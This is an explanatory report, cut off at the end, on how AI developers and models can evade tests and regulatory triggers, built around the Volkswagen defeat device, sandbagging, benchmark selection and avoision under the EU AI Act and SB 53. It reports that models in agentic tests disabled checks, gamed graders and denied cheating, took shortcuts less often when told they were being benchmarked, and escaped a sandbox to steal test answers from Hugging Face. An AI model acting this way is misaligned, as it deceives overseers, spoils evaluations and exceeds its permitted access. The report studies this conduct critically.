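# Whether tests of AI systems can be made robust to evasion by developers

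## What does it mean for a developer to evade a test?

Many rules for artificial intelligence apply only when a measurement comes out a certain way. A statute may cover only systems trained with more than a stated amount of computing, and a safety policy may prevent the release of a system that scores too well on questions about weapons. The measured fact that makes a rule apply is called its trigger. The developer has a stake in the result and often controls the system, the paperwork and the test conditions. Evasion is deliberate conduct by a developer, whether legal or illegal, that stops a test or trigger from reflecting what it was meant to measure.

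The fullest public record of a company doing this concerns diesel cars.

### The Volkswagen case

Regulators in the United States and Europe test a car model before its maker may sell it. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, which lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follows a fixed profile of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American profile, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. It is public so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test. The drawback, Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*, is that a manufacturer knows in advance what every second of a test looks like. For Volkswagen's diesels, the measurement that mattered was nitrogen oxides (NOx). The American limit was 43.5 milligrams per kilometre, less than a quarter of the European one, according to Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) in *Defeat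 devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, a briefing from a research organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT).

Contag and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of the engine control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. The software had a yes-or-no variable, labelled "acoustic condition", for whether a test might be under way. The variable was set to "test" when the engine started within certain limits of temperature and air pressure, which almost any start would meet. The software then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It stored pairs of curves, each pair showing the least and the most distance that a car on a known test could have covered by a given moment. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every pair, it could not be on any of those tests, and the variable changed to "driving".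 Other parts of the software used the variable to choose between two sets of engine settings, only one of which was clean.

Earlier versions of the software held seven profiles, each a pair of curves, and later versions held ten. Some of the added profiles were loose, including one that matched ten different official tests, and the software also checked the steering wheel. Nobody steers a car on a dynamometer, so the software treated a wheel turned more than 20 degrees from centre as a sign that the car was on a real road.

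The detector crudely treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. Misclassifying an ordinary drive only reduced the car's performance a little, but missing a test would have exposed Volkswagen. A detector like this can be wrong often, as long as its errors are ordinary drives treated as tests.

The road tests that led to the discovery of Volkswagen's defeat device were meant to show European legislators that diesels with low NOx emissions were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. The ICCT asked for proposals to test American models in November 2012 and awarded West Virginia University about $69,387 for the work, according to project slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted three diesels with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions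 Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The same two cars passed the official test in the laboratory of California's air regulator, emitting 22 and 16 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The third car exceeded the limit only on steep rural roads, so road driving alone could not easily explain the other two cars' emissions. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and warned that three cars could not support a general conclusion. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the device's existence to the Californian regulator in September 2015, almost sixteen months after the report.

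The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected American cars at about 590,000 and their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. In the firmware study, Contag and colleagues wrote a program to look for the acoustic condition and ran it on 926 versions of the engine software spanning eight years. It found a potential defeat device in 406. Patringenaru (2017), in *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, reports that much of this code had been available all along on Volkswagen's site for repair shops and on forums for car enthusiasts. The supplier Bosch appears to have written the code, and Volkswagen set its parameters. The Fiat 500X, which also used a Bosch control unit, had a far simpler device that ran full emission controls only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started,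 about the length of many official tests.

### What the law calls a defeat device

Muncrief and colleagues compare the American and European regulations on defeat devices. The American definition is broader and more exact than the everyday one, which covers anything that cheats an emissions test. It applies to any element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter to adjust the emission controls, if that element makes the controls less effective under conditions "which may reasonably be expected to be encountered" in normal use. There are exceptions, mainly for protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, for starting the engine, and for conditions that the official test already covers.

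That wording does not require the car to recognise a test. It would cover a car whose controls weakened on every cool day for no good reason. Courts have disagreed about whether to read such a rule this way. The law firm Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) summarises a December 2020 judgment in which the EU's highest court read "defeat device" broadly, to include a device that improves emission control during approval tests even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a London case with around 1.6 million claimants, the judge read the term narrowly. The device must sense some parameter of the test, and its purpose must be to make the controls work better when it does. Proof that the controls worked less well elsewhere was not enough.

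The High Court rejected most of the main allegations, but it added that under a broader reading of "defeat device", cars from every lead manufacturer in the trial would have contained one. The claimants' lawyers call the ruling significantly narrower than the law elsewhere in Europe and say they may appeal (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). The core feature that carries over to AI is a design that recognises test conditions and behaves better under them than in ordinary use, as the Volkswagen device did. Whether someone must have intended this is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for AI than for cars.

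### Models, and why their tests are proxies

An AI model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a piece of text, and computes an output, such as the next word of a reply. Numbers called weights determine what the function does, and a large language model has billions of them. In training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually much shorter, that gives it a manner, a skill or a habit of refusing certain requests. Most users reach the model only through a deployment pipeline, the software that adds standing instructions to the user's text, selects which version of the model will answer, connects tools such as web search, and filters inputs and outputs.

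A developer could make a system behave differently in tests than in use at any of these points. Contag and colleagues could plot Volkswagen's curves and see that one of them followed the FTP-75, because the firmware stored the curves as a table of numbers with a specific function. A habit learned in fine-tuning is harder to read from a model's weights, because it is spread over numbers whose individual meaning is mostly unclear. A switch in the pipeline would be ordinary readable code, but it would sit on the developer's own servers, where outside researchers cannot download it.

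Any test of such a system is a proxy. A few hundred questions about virology stand in for what the model could help somebody do in a laboratory, just as half an hour on a dynamometer stands in for years of driving. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that an indicator stops tracking what it used to track once people reward or select by it. A little algebra shows why. Write a score as

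S = Q + E

where Q is the property of interest and E is everything else that moves the score, such as familiarity with the question format, memorised answers or luck. While nothing depends on S, E is mostly noise and S is a fair guide to Q. Once permission to sell depends on S, the developer can improve it through either term and will be drawn to the cheaper one. For Volkswagen the honest route was expensive. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the soot filter in normal use would have lasted only 50,000 miles of the 120,000 that the rules demanded, so the company had reason to spare it. Some stored curves cost next to nothing.

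The law applies even when no developer cheats. If twenty firms submit models and a buyer picks the one with the highest score, that model probably has a high Q, but it probably also has an E well above average.

### The defeat device in AI

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea of a defeat device, which comes from cars, to AI. A defeat device in an AI system must have three parts: a detector that responds to signs of a test, a concealed switch in behaviour that depends on the detector, and a gap between test and ordinary use that favours the developer. A model that merely does worse on unfamiliar questions is not a defeat device, because nothing in it responds to whether it is being tested.

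A result that "favours" the developer is sometimes a low score. Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated criterion, the number that counts as a pass, from its intended one, an accurate reading of the underlying property. Volkswagen's engines met the stated criterion but prevented an accurate reading of their emissions. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, does the same, whether the developer arranged it or the model chose it. For example, a model can pass a test about weapons by pretending not to know the answers.

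Ferrara's opening example is a less clear case of a defeat device. In April 2025 Meta submitted a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its submission policy as it expected, and changed the policy. Ferrara counts the incident as a defeat device with the leaderboard's queries as the cue. But no component of the system detected anything. Meta chose which model to submit, under a name that included "Experimental". This looks more like submitting a specially prepared car for testing than hiding a switch in an ordinary one, and a regulator would need a different defence against it.

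A safety filter is a better test case for the definition. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests in a well-known public test set, but only 70 when the same requests are reworded. (The figures are invented.) The developer may have an innocent explanation. Real attackers copy published prompts, so it makes sense to train the filter on them, and the filter blocks those prompts whether a customer or a tester sends them. Yet the published score overstates users' protection against reworded requests by 29 percentage points.

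Whether a developer has evaded a test depends on the definition. Purpose would be decisive under the High Court's test, so a developer could train on known attacks to stop attackers, but not because the regulator will use them. Under the American wording, weaker performance in normal use would count as evasion unless an exception applied. Ferrara's definition leaves out intent. It excludes an "honest safety filter" because the filter refuses openly and its operator also wants it to refuse in ordinary use. But it counts undisclosed overlap between training data and test questions as a defeat device, even if the overlap is accidental. If this definition were extended to the invented filter, the outcome would depend on disclosure, because the 99 no longer misleads anyone once the developer has told the regulator that the test set was in the training data. That seems the most workable approach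 for a regulator, which can check a disclosure far more easily than a motive.

A tester can measure the gap without settling any of this. The tester keeps the request the same, changes only how closely it resembles the known test, and checks whether the blocking rate changes. Ferrara proposes a similar protocol that varies one suspected cue at a time, though he reports no trial of it and notes that it would miss a cue nobody had thought to vary.

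### Avoidance, avoision, fraud, and models that cheat unasked

A developer that trains a smaller and weaker model because a rule covers only larger ones has avoided the rule lawfully. This is not evasion, because the rule's trigger still measures the model accurately, and the rule-maker may even have hoped for this result. In a less comfortable example, both sides in the London car emissions case agreed that the vehicles did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test, so higher emissions on the road were not in themselves a breach.

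Avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", is conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. After the Volkswagen scandal, tests found that several Renault diesels exceeded the limits by four to five times. Renault explained that the cars cut back one of their NOx controls below 17 °C and above 35 °C to protect the engine, which the European rule appeared to allow. Muncrief and colleagues note that Paris is below 17 °C 83% of the time, and they found the engineering case hard to follow. The French government said it had found no technology meant to cheat. A later judgment can change whether such conduct complies with the letter of the law. The European court held in 2020 that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging does not justify a defeat device. The High Court took a more lenient view of what counts as a defeat device, but it also limited the rule's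 exception to immediate risks that create a specific hazard on the road.

Evasion becomes fraud when the developer also gives the authority a false account. American rules require a car manufacturer to list every device that adjusts the emission controls and to justify each one that weakens them. Regulators could not have approved Volkswagen's switch if the company had described it honestly on that list. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. Its cars were dirtier than Renault's, but the two cases differed legally mainly in what Volkswagen had hidden and from whom.

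The remaining case, in which the model itself cheats, has no counterpart in cars. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, searched the logs of past tests in which models worked as agents, using tools over many steps. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that spoils the measurement. Some models had found the answers online. Others had gamed the automatic grader. On coding tasks they disabled the checks their code was supposed to pass, and on security tasks they crashed a server by flooding it instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman found successes due to cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs for each kind of cheating on two well-known benchmarks and in 4.8% of logs on an internal one, though the true shares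 may be higher.

Later figures are much higher. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. A Chinese account of the same study, by 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 security tasks and audited every run. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1%, so about 15% of runs passed without an honest solution. Explicit prohibitions and threats of failure reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and such prompts increased it in four models. The higher figures suggest that the early estimates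 were far too low, but they are weak evidence of a trend, because the three studies count different things on different tasks and Kouremetis's audit was closer than an automated search of old logs.

None of this is evasion by the developer if the developer neither arranged it nor knew about it. The UK institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intent to deceive. But a model can acquire something close to a defeat device in the same unplanned way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Training that penalises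 cheating mainly where graders catch it could produce this pattern. Ferrara calls such devices emergent and puts 19 of his 30 documented cases in that class, though he concedes that critics dispute some of the central experiments and that the law has no settled way to assign blame for these devices.

It can be hard to distinguish a model that learned by itself to behave better under test from a developer that is evading the test. A company that notices this behavior and submits the score without disclosing it has made a deliberate choice, even though it did not design the behavior. A developer accused of evasion can also say that the behavior emerged in training. Volkswagen had no such explanation for its cars' behavior in emissions tests, and outsiders will often be unable to refute it when an AI developer offers it.

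### What the developer knows, controls and risks

How well a defence against evasion works depends on how accurate its assumptions about the developer are. Test designers should plan for a commercial developer that would comply to avoid ruin but would evade the test if evasion were cheap and safe.

The developer knows the rule, the threshold, the general form of the test and every published test question, though it may not know questions that the tester has kept back. It also learns, as Volkswagen did when it went from seven profiles to ten. Like Volkswagen's, its detector can err in one direction, treating doubtful cases as tests so that the system behaves well. The tester can make some use of this. The more closely tests resemble ordinary use, the more ordinary use the developer has to treat as a possible test, and the less it gains from the detector. If the two were indistinguishable,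 the system could pass only by behaving well all the time.

An AI developer has more control over testing than a carmaker does. California's regulator could put a Volkswagen on its own dynamometer, and Thompson and colleagues could drive one to Seattle and back. A tester of a closed AI model typically sends questions to a machine that the developer owns, running software that the developer can change overnight. The developer also holds the training records, writes the documentation and chooses which version to submit. Models with downloadable weights are an exception because anybody can run them, though a company may still serve its customers something different.

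The developer's expected cost of detection is the penalty, weighted by the chance of being caught and how long that would take. Contag and colleagues think that a software device is nearly impossible to find during a black-box test, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and that regulators must therefore rely on heavy fines. Volkswagen sold affected cars from the 2009 model year until 2015, and the project that exposed it was small, cheap and designed to answer a different question. A developer reasoning from this record would expect a modest chance of a large penalty after a long delay.

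A developer that evades a test still wants customers to have the full product they pay for, so making the model behave everywhere as it does under test would defeat the purpose of evading. Some difference between test and use therefore has to remain, and a tester who can observe both has a chance of measuring it.

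## How can a developer keep a product outside a rule's reach?

Volkswagen could not sell cars in America without emissions tests, so it cheated on them. An AI developer can sometimes avoid a required test altogether by changing the product, how it is described or how it is released. How easily the developer can do this depends on what triggers the rule and how much of that the developer controls.

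### What triggers the main rules

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI into classes. It bans some practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended for listed fields such as education. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and are stricter for models with "systemic risk". The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

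Three American states have laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) of training compute. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

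Companies also set their own triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. SB 53 makes such promises legally binding by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

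| Rule | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use in a listed field, such as education | The strictest duties for AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Notification, documentation, transparency and cybersecurity duties |
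| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP; for the fuller duties, also annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework (large developers); a transparency report when a new model goes to a third party |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for frontier developers | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Status as a large frontier developer | Similar duties; annual independent audits from 2028 |
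| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company's own finding that a model is High or Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A developer chooses how much compute to use, what purpose to state for a product and when to release it, but its revenue is harder to manipulate. Few companies would cut their sales to escape a reporting duty. Splitting the business does not help in California, because SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and a small company with a very capable model would escape the law's fuller duties.

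### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for avoision opportunities in the AI Act. They listed a tactic only if it complied with the Act's wording, went against its intent and made economic sense for the firm. The savings could be large, since they cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and adds up to 17% to development costs.

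They sort the tactics into three tiers by how much of the Act a firm would escape. Scope tactics put a product outside the Act. Exemption tactics fit the product into one of the Act's exceptions, which lifts some or all of the duties. Category tactics leave the product under the Act but move it, or its maker, into a class with lighter duties.

A video search service illustrates the scope tier. The Act applies to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. Suppose AI models on servers outside the EU label the speech, images and sounds in each video, and a conventional program, also there, merges those labels into a single tag by fixed rules. Only the tag enters the EU, where it helps people search for videos. The firm could argue that Europeans are using the output of ordinary software, not of an AI system. A person abroad can also serve as the extra layer, reading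 the model's assessment and making the decision that affects someone in Europe. Neither layer necessarily reduces the risk, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and a rule-based program passes on the errors it receives.

The argument looks weak given the Act's wording. The Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations among the outputs, so a system that only advises a human can still qualify. The exclusion for conventional software covers systems based on rules defined solely by people, so it probably does not cover a chain that starts with several AI models. But courts have not yet interpreted these provisions, and a firm could rely on the argument until they do.

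A firm can claim an exemption by presenting commercial work as research. The EU AI Act exempts systems and models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it does not clearly exclude corporate research. A firm could move a project into its research division, publish little or nothing, and patent the results to keep competitors out. The word "solely" limits this tactic, since the firm would lose the exemption once it commercialised the system. Leakage from research into products is a harder problem, because the same staff often do both and a dataset from the exempt project can end up in a product without anyone recording where it came from. Yew and colleagues call it wilful blindness when a firm expects this and does not check. They see a similar problem with the exemptions for open-source AI, which a firm might claim while withholding documentation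 or releasing a model that few others can afford to run.

The choice of benchmarks can affect a model's category. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators may judge by benchmarks, among other tools. This rule gives developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to want low ones. A developer could run many benchmarks and base its case on those where the model did badly. In the earlier equation, S = Q + E, it would be selecting the tests with the lowest E. As an invented example, suppose that ten benchmarks measure the same ability, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of all ten would typically be within 2 points of the truth. The average of the lowest three would understate the ability by about 5 points, even though every reported score was genuine.

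Choosing which benchmark results to report requires no change to the model, unlike sandbagging, which Yew and colleagues also list. It would matter most to developers whose models are below the EU AI Act's compute threshold, or to those above it who ask the Commission for an exception. A regulator could prevent it by naming the benchmarks in advance or requiring developers to report every result.

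Other tactics in the category tier depend on labels. A firm could market a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, because general-purpose models carry lighter duties than high-risk systems. A business that adapts another company's high-risk system takes on the original provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", so it might change the system's instructions instead of fine-tuning it, even where the effect is the same. Another tactic in this tier is to stay below the compute threshold, for example by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

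Most of these examples are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoision of the AI Act when they wrote, and that court rulings may make some of the tactics implausible. They support their examples with precedents from other fields, such as a 2001 model that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck, which put it under easier environmental rules than a passenger car. These precedents show that firms design products around legal categories, but not that any particular argument about the AI Act would succeed.

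Nvidia has redesigned AI chips to comply with US export rules, and each time the government needed a new rule to restrict the redesigned chips. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within that limit. The government changed the limits in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In 2025 the government introduced new licensing requirements.

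### Models that stay inside the company

Some duties apply only when a developer makes a model available to others. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This duty does not apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

A company may have good reasons to keep a model internal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios describes a concern about safety, not regulation, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.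 But a rule triggered by release doesn't cover an internal model, whatever the company's motive for keeping it internal, and a model that seems too dangerous to release is the kind that safety rules are meant to cover.

A model can do harm without being released, as two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, showed in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the California Department of Justice alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its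 agents more than 80 times during testing.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California in August to strengthen the law.

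The law partly covers a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer's framework must cover how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from that use, and the developer must send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, and stealing test answers from one company falls well short of that.

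The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in 2026, would create similar duties nationally. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, it combines the main elements of SB 53 and RAISE and includes reporting on the risks of internal use.

The AI Act leaves developers more room to keep a model out of scope. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a general-purpose model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for the company's products, or helps train the next model the company will sell, would be a difficult case, because the developer could call this work internal and a regulator could argue that the product would not exist without it.

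California's suit over the July attack relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws set no compute threshold or release date that a developer could avoid, but a state usually invokes them only after something has gone wrong, and it then needs evidence that the company holds. Outsiders can at least run their own tests if the model has been released. In September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

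### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Because SB 53 handles internal risk mainly through company frameworks, its effect depends on what those frameworks require. The first public dispute over these requirements began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity and the first of its models overall to be treated that way. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding its abilities.

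Both sides base their readings on the same row of a table in the framework. One column requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and sets no further condition. Another column describes the risk that such a model could escape OpenAI's controls if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column as written. OpenAI said that the condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards, so a model needs them only if it has both abilities. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to state this meaning more explicitly in future versions.

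OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the only misalignment danger in that row does assume autonomy. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had already concluded that High cybersecurity ability would "probably" trigger these safeguards. Its author had no stake in a dispute over a release. OpenAI published its clarification only when it released the model for which the condition mattered.

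The system card also shows that OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. The company labelled the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no robust test and was relying on substitutes. Yet the system card describes the model's performance on simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that CAISI's testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to provide the safeguards. It conceded that its existing monitoring of internal use, which did not operate in real time, would not have been adequate for that purpose.

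The case may not be evasion, because none of this shows that OpenAI wrote an ambiguous sentence in 2025 to escape a duty in 2026. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no ruling or penalty over this release had become public.

The July attack made it harder to rely on a lack of autonomy, since the models involved reportedly worked on their own for days. It also started a similar argument about the Critical threshold. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had plainly done so but acknowledged that the quoted phrase was open to dispute, Nolan reports. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether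 they had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It then paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and began to rewrite the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

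The company that must obey these thresholds also writes and interprets them. SB 53 leaves this problem in place because it lets a developer choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. A developer could now face penalties for breaking a precise promise, so it has a reason to promise less or write more vaguely.

### Legal replies and their costs

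One response is to define a rule by what AI does rather than how it works. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, illustrate the case for this with genetically modified crops. European law targeted crops that breeders had altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks. A rule about the traits would have covered both methods. Wang and colleagues argue that compute thresholds have the same weakness, since they can miss a misinformation bot that needs little compute, and that they can also catch a harmless climate model.

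Rules based on purpose also have a weakness, because the developer usually states the purpose. The teaching product marketed as a general-purpose model exploits this. A regulator can limit the tactic by looking at who actually uses the product, but usually only after its release. For dangers that a regulator must prevent in advance, Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers if a rule about uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Catastrophic misuse of a frontier model could plausibly meet all three conditions. A purpose-based rule would be little help with a model like those that attacked Hugging Face, because no developer would state that kind of harm as a purpose.

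The AI Act's most useful backstop is Article 51, under which the Commission may designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A developer that has cut its compute or picked flattering benchmarks therefore cannot be sure of escaping designation. User numbers are especially hard to disguise, since a developer wants customers. However, the Commission still needs to learn what the model can do, largely from information that the developer holds, and it would struggle to designate a model it does not know about.

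Legislators can also write rules against circumvention. Many tax codes have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets authorities disregard an arrangement that exists mainly to avoid tax. The AI Act has a narrower provision. To prevent circumvention, it covers foreign providers whose systems' output is intended for use in the Union (Recital 22). Yew and colleagues doubt that this resolves the case of a human decision-maker abroad, because the firm can still argue that a person, not an AI system, produced the final output. They recommend that legislators state explicitly that adding human or software layers does not take a system out of the Act. Specific clauses like this one and SB 53's rule on affiliates are easy to apply, but they only block tactics that somebody has already thought of.

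Technical standards could supply more detail without a new law. European standards bodies are drafting standards for the AI Act, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply. Yew and colleagues suggest that standards could specify which benchmarks count, what a firm must release to claim the open-source exemption, and how to add up compute when training is spread over many machines. They also want independent assessors to replace some of the self-assessment the Act relies on. But firms can lobby the bodies that write the standards. Yew and colleagues mention this problem but leave it outside their taxonomy.

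The main objection to broad wording is that it burdens honest firms. A firm that cannot tell whether a rule covers its product must pay for legal advice or for compliance it may not need, or drop the product. A €400,000 bill that a large developer would barely notice could end a small one's project, and the AI Act is meant to help small firms compete. This objection applies less to designation than to a general anti-avoidance rule. With designation, a developer below the compute threshold learns from a decision about its own model that the stricter duties now apply, whereas under a general rule it might learn in court that they had applied all along. The objection is weaker still for the few developers with revenue above $500 million, because they can afford to ask a regulator what a rule means before they release a model.

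Another objection is that designing around a rule can be useful. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes sometimes lead to innovation that benefits society, and that they may be inherent in written law. They mention companies that process personal data on users' own devices, partly to avoid the duties that European privacy law places on whoever controls the data. If the data does stay on the device, the company has avoided those duties by removing much of the danger they were meant to address. The seed producers avoided their duties without removing the danger, and may have increased it. A regulator that wants to allow the first kind of redesign and stop the second has to measure the risk itself, which is harder than checking whether a product meets the rule's trigger.

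## Are rules based on training compute harder to game?

An input-focused rule applies to a system based on what went into it, such as compute or training data. It leaves developers less freedom than a rule based on a product's purpose, which they can word to suit the rule, or on benchmark scores, which they can report selectively. A model can also sandbag a virology test by deliberately performing poorly, but that doesn't change how many operations were used to train it.

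The developer also knows the compute early, because it has to reserve the chips before training, whereas a model's abilities can't be measured until the model exists. The EU's AI Act makes use of this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer should therefore estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, it should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

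A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to how dangerous a model is. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's compute, size and data and how well it predicts text. Models trained with more compute have generally predicted text better and had broader abilities. But this is a statistical tendency, so a compute rule could be hard to game and still cover the wrong models.

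### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

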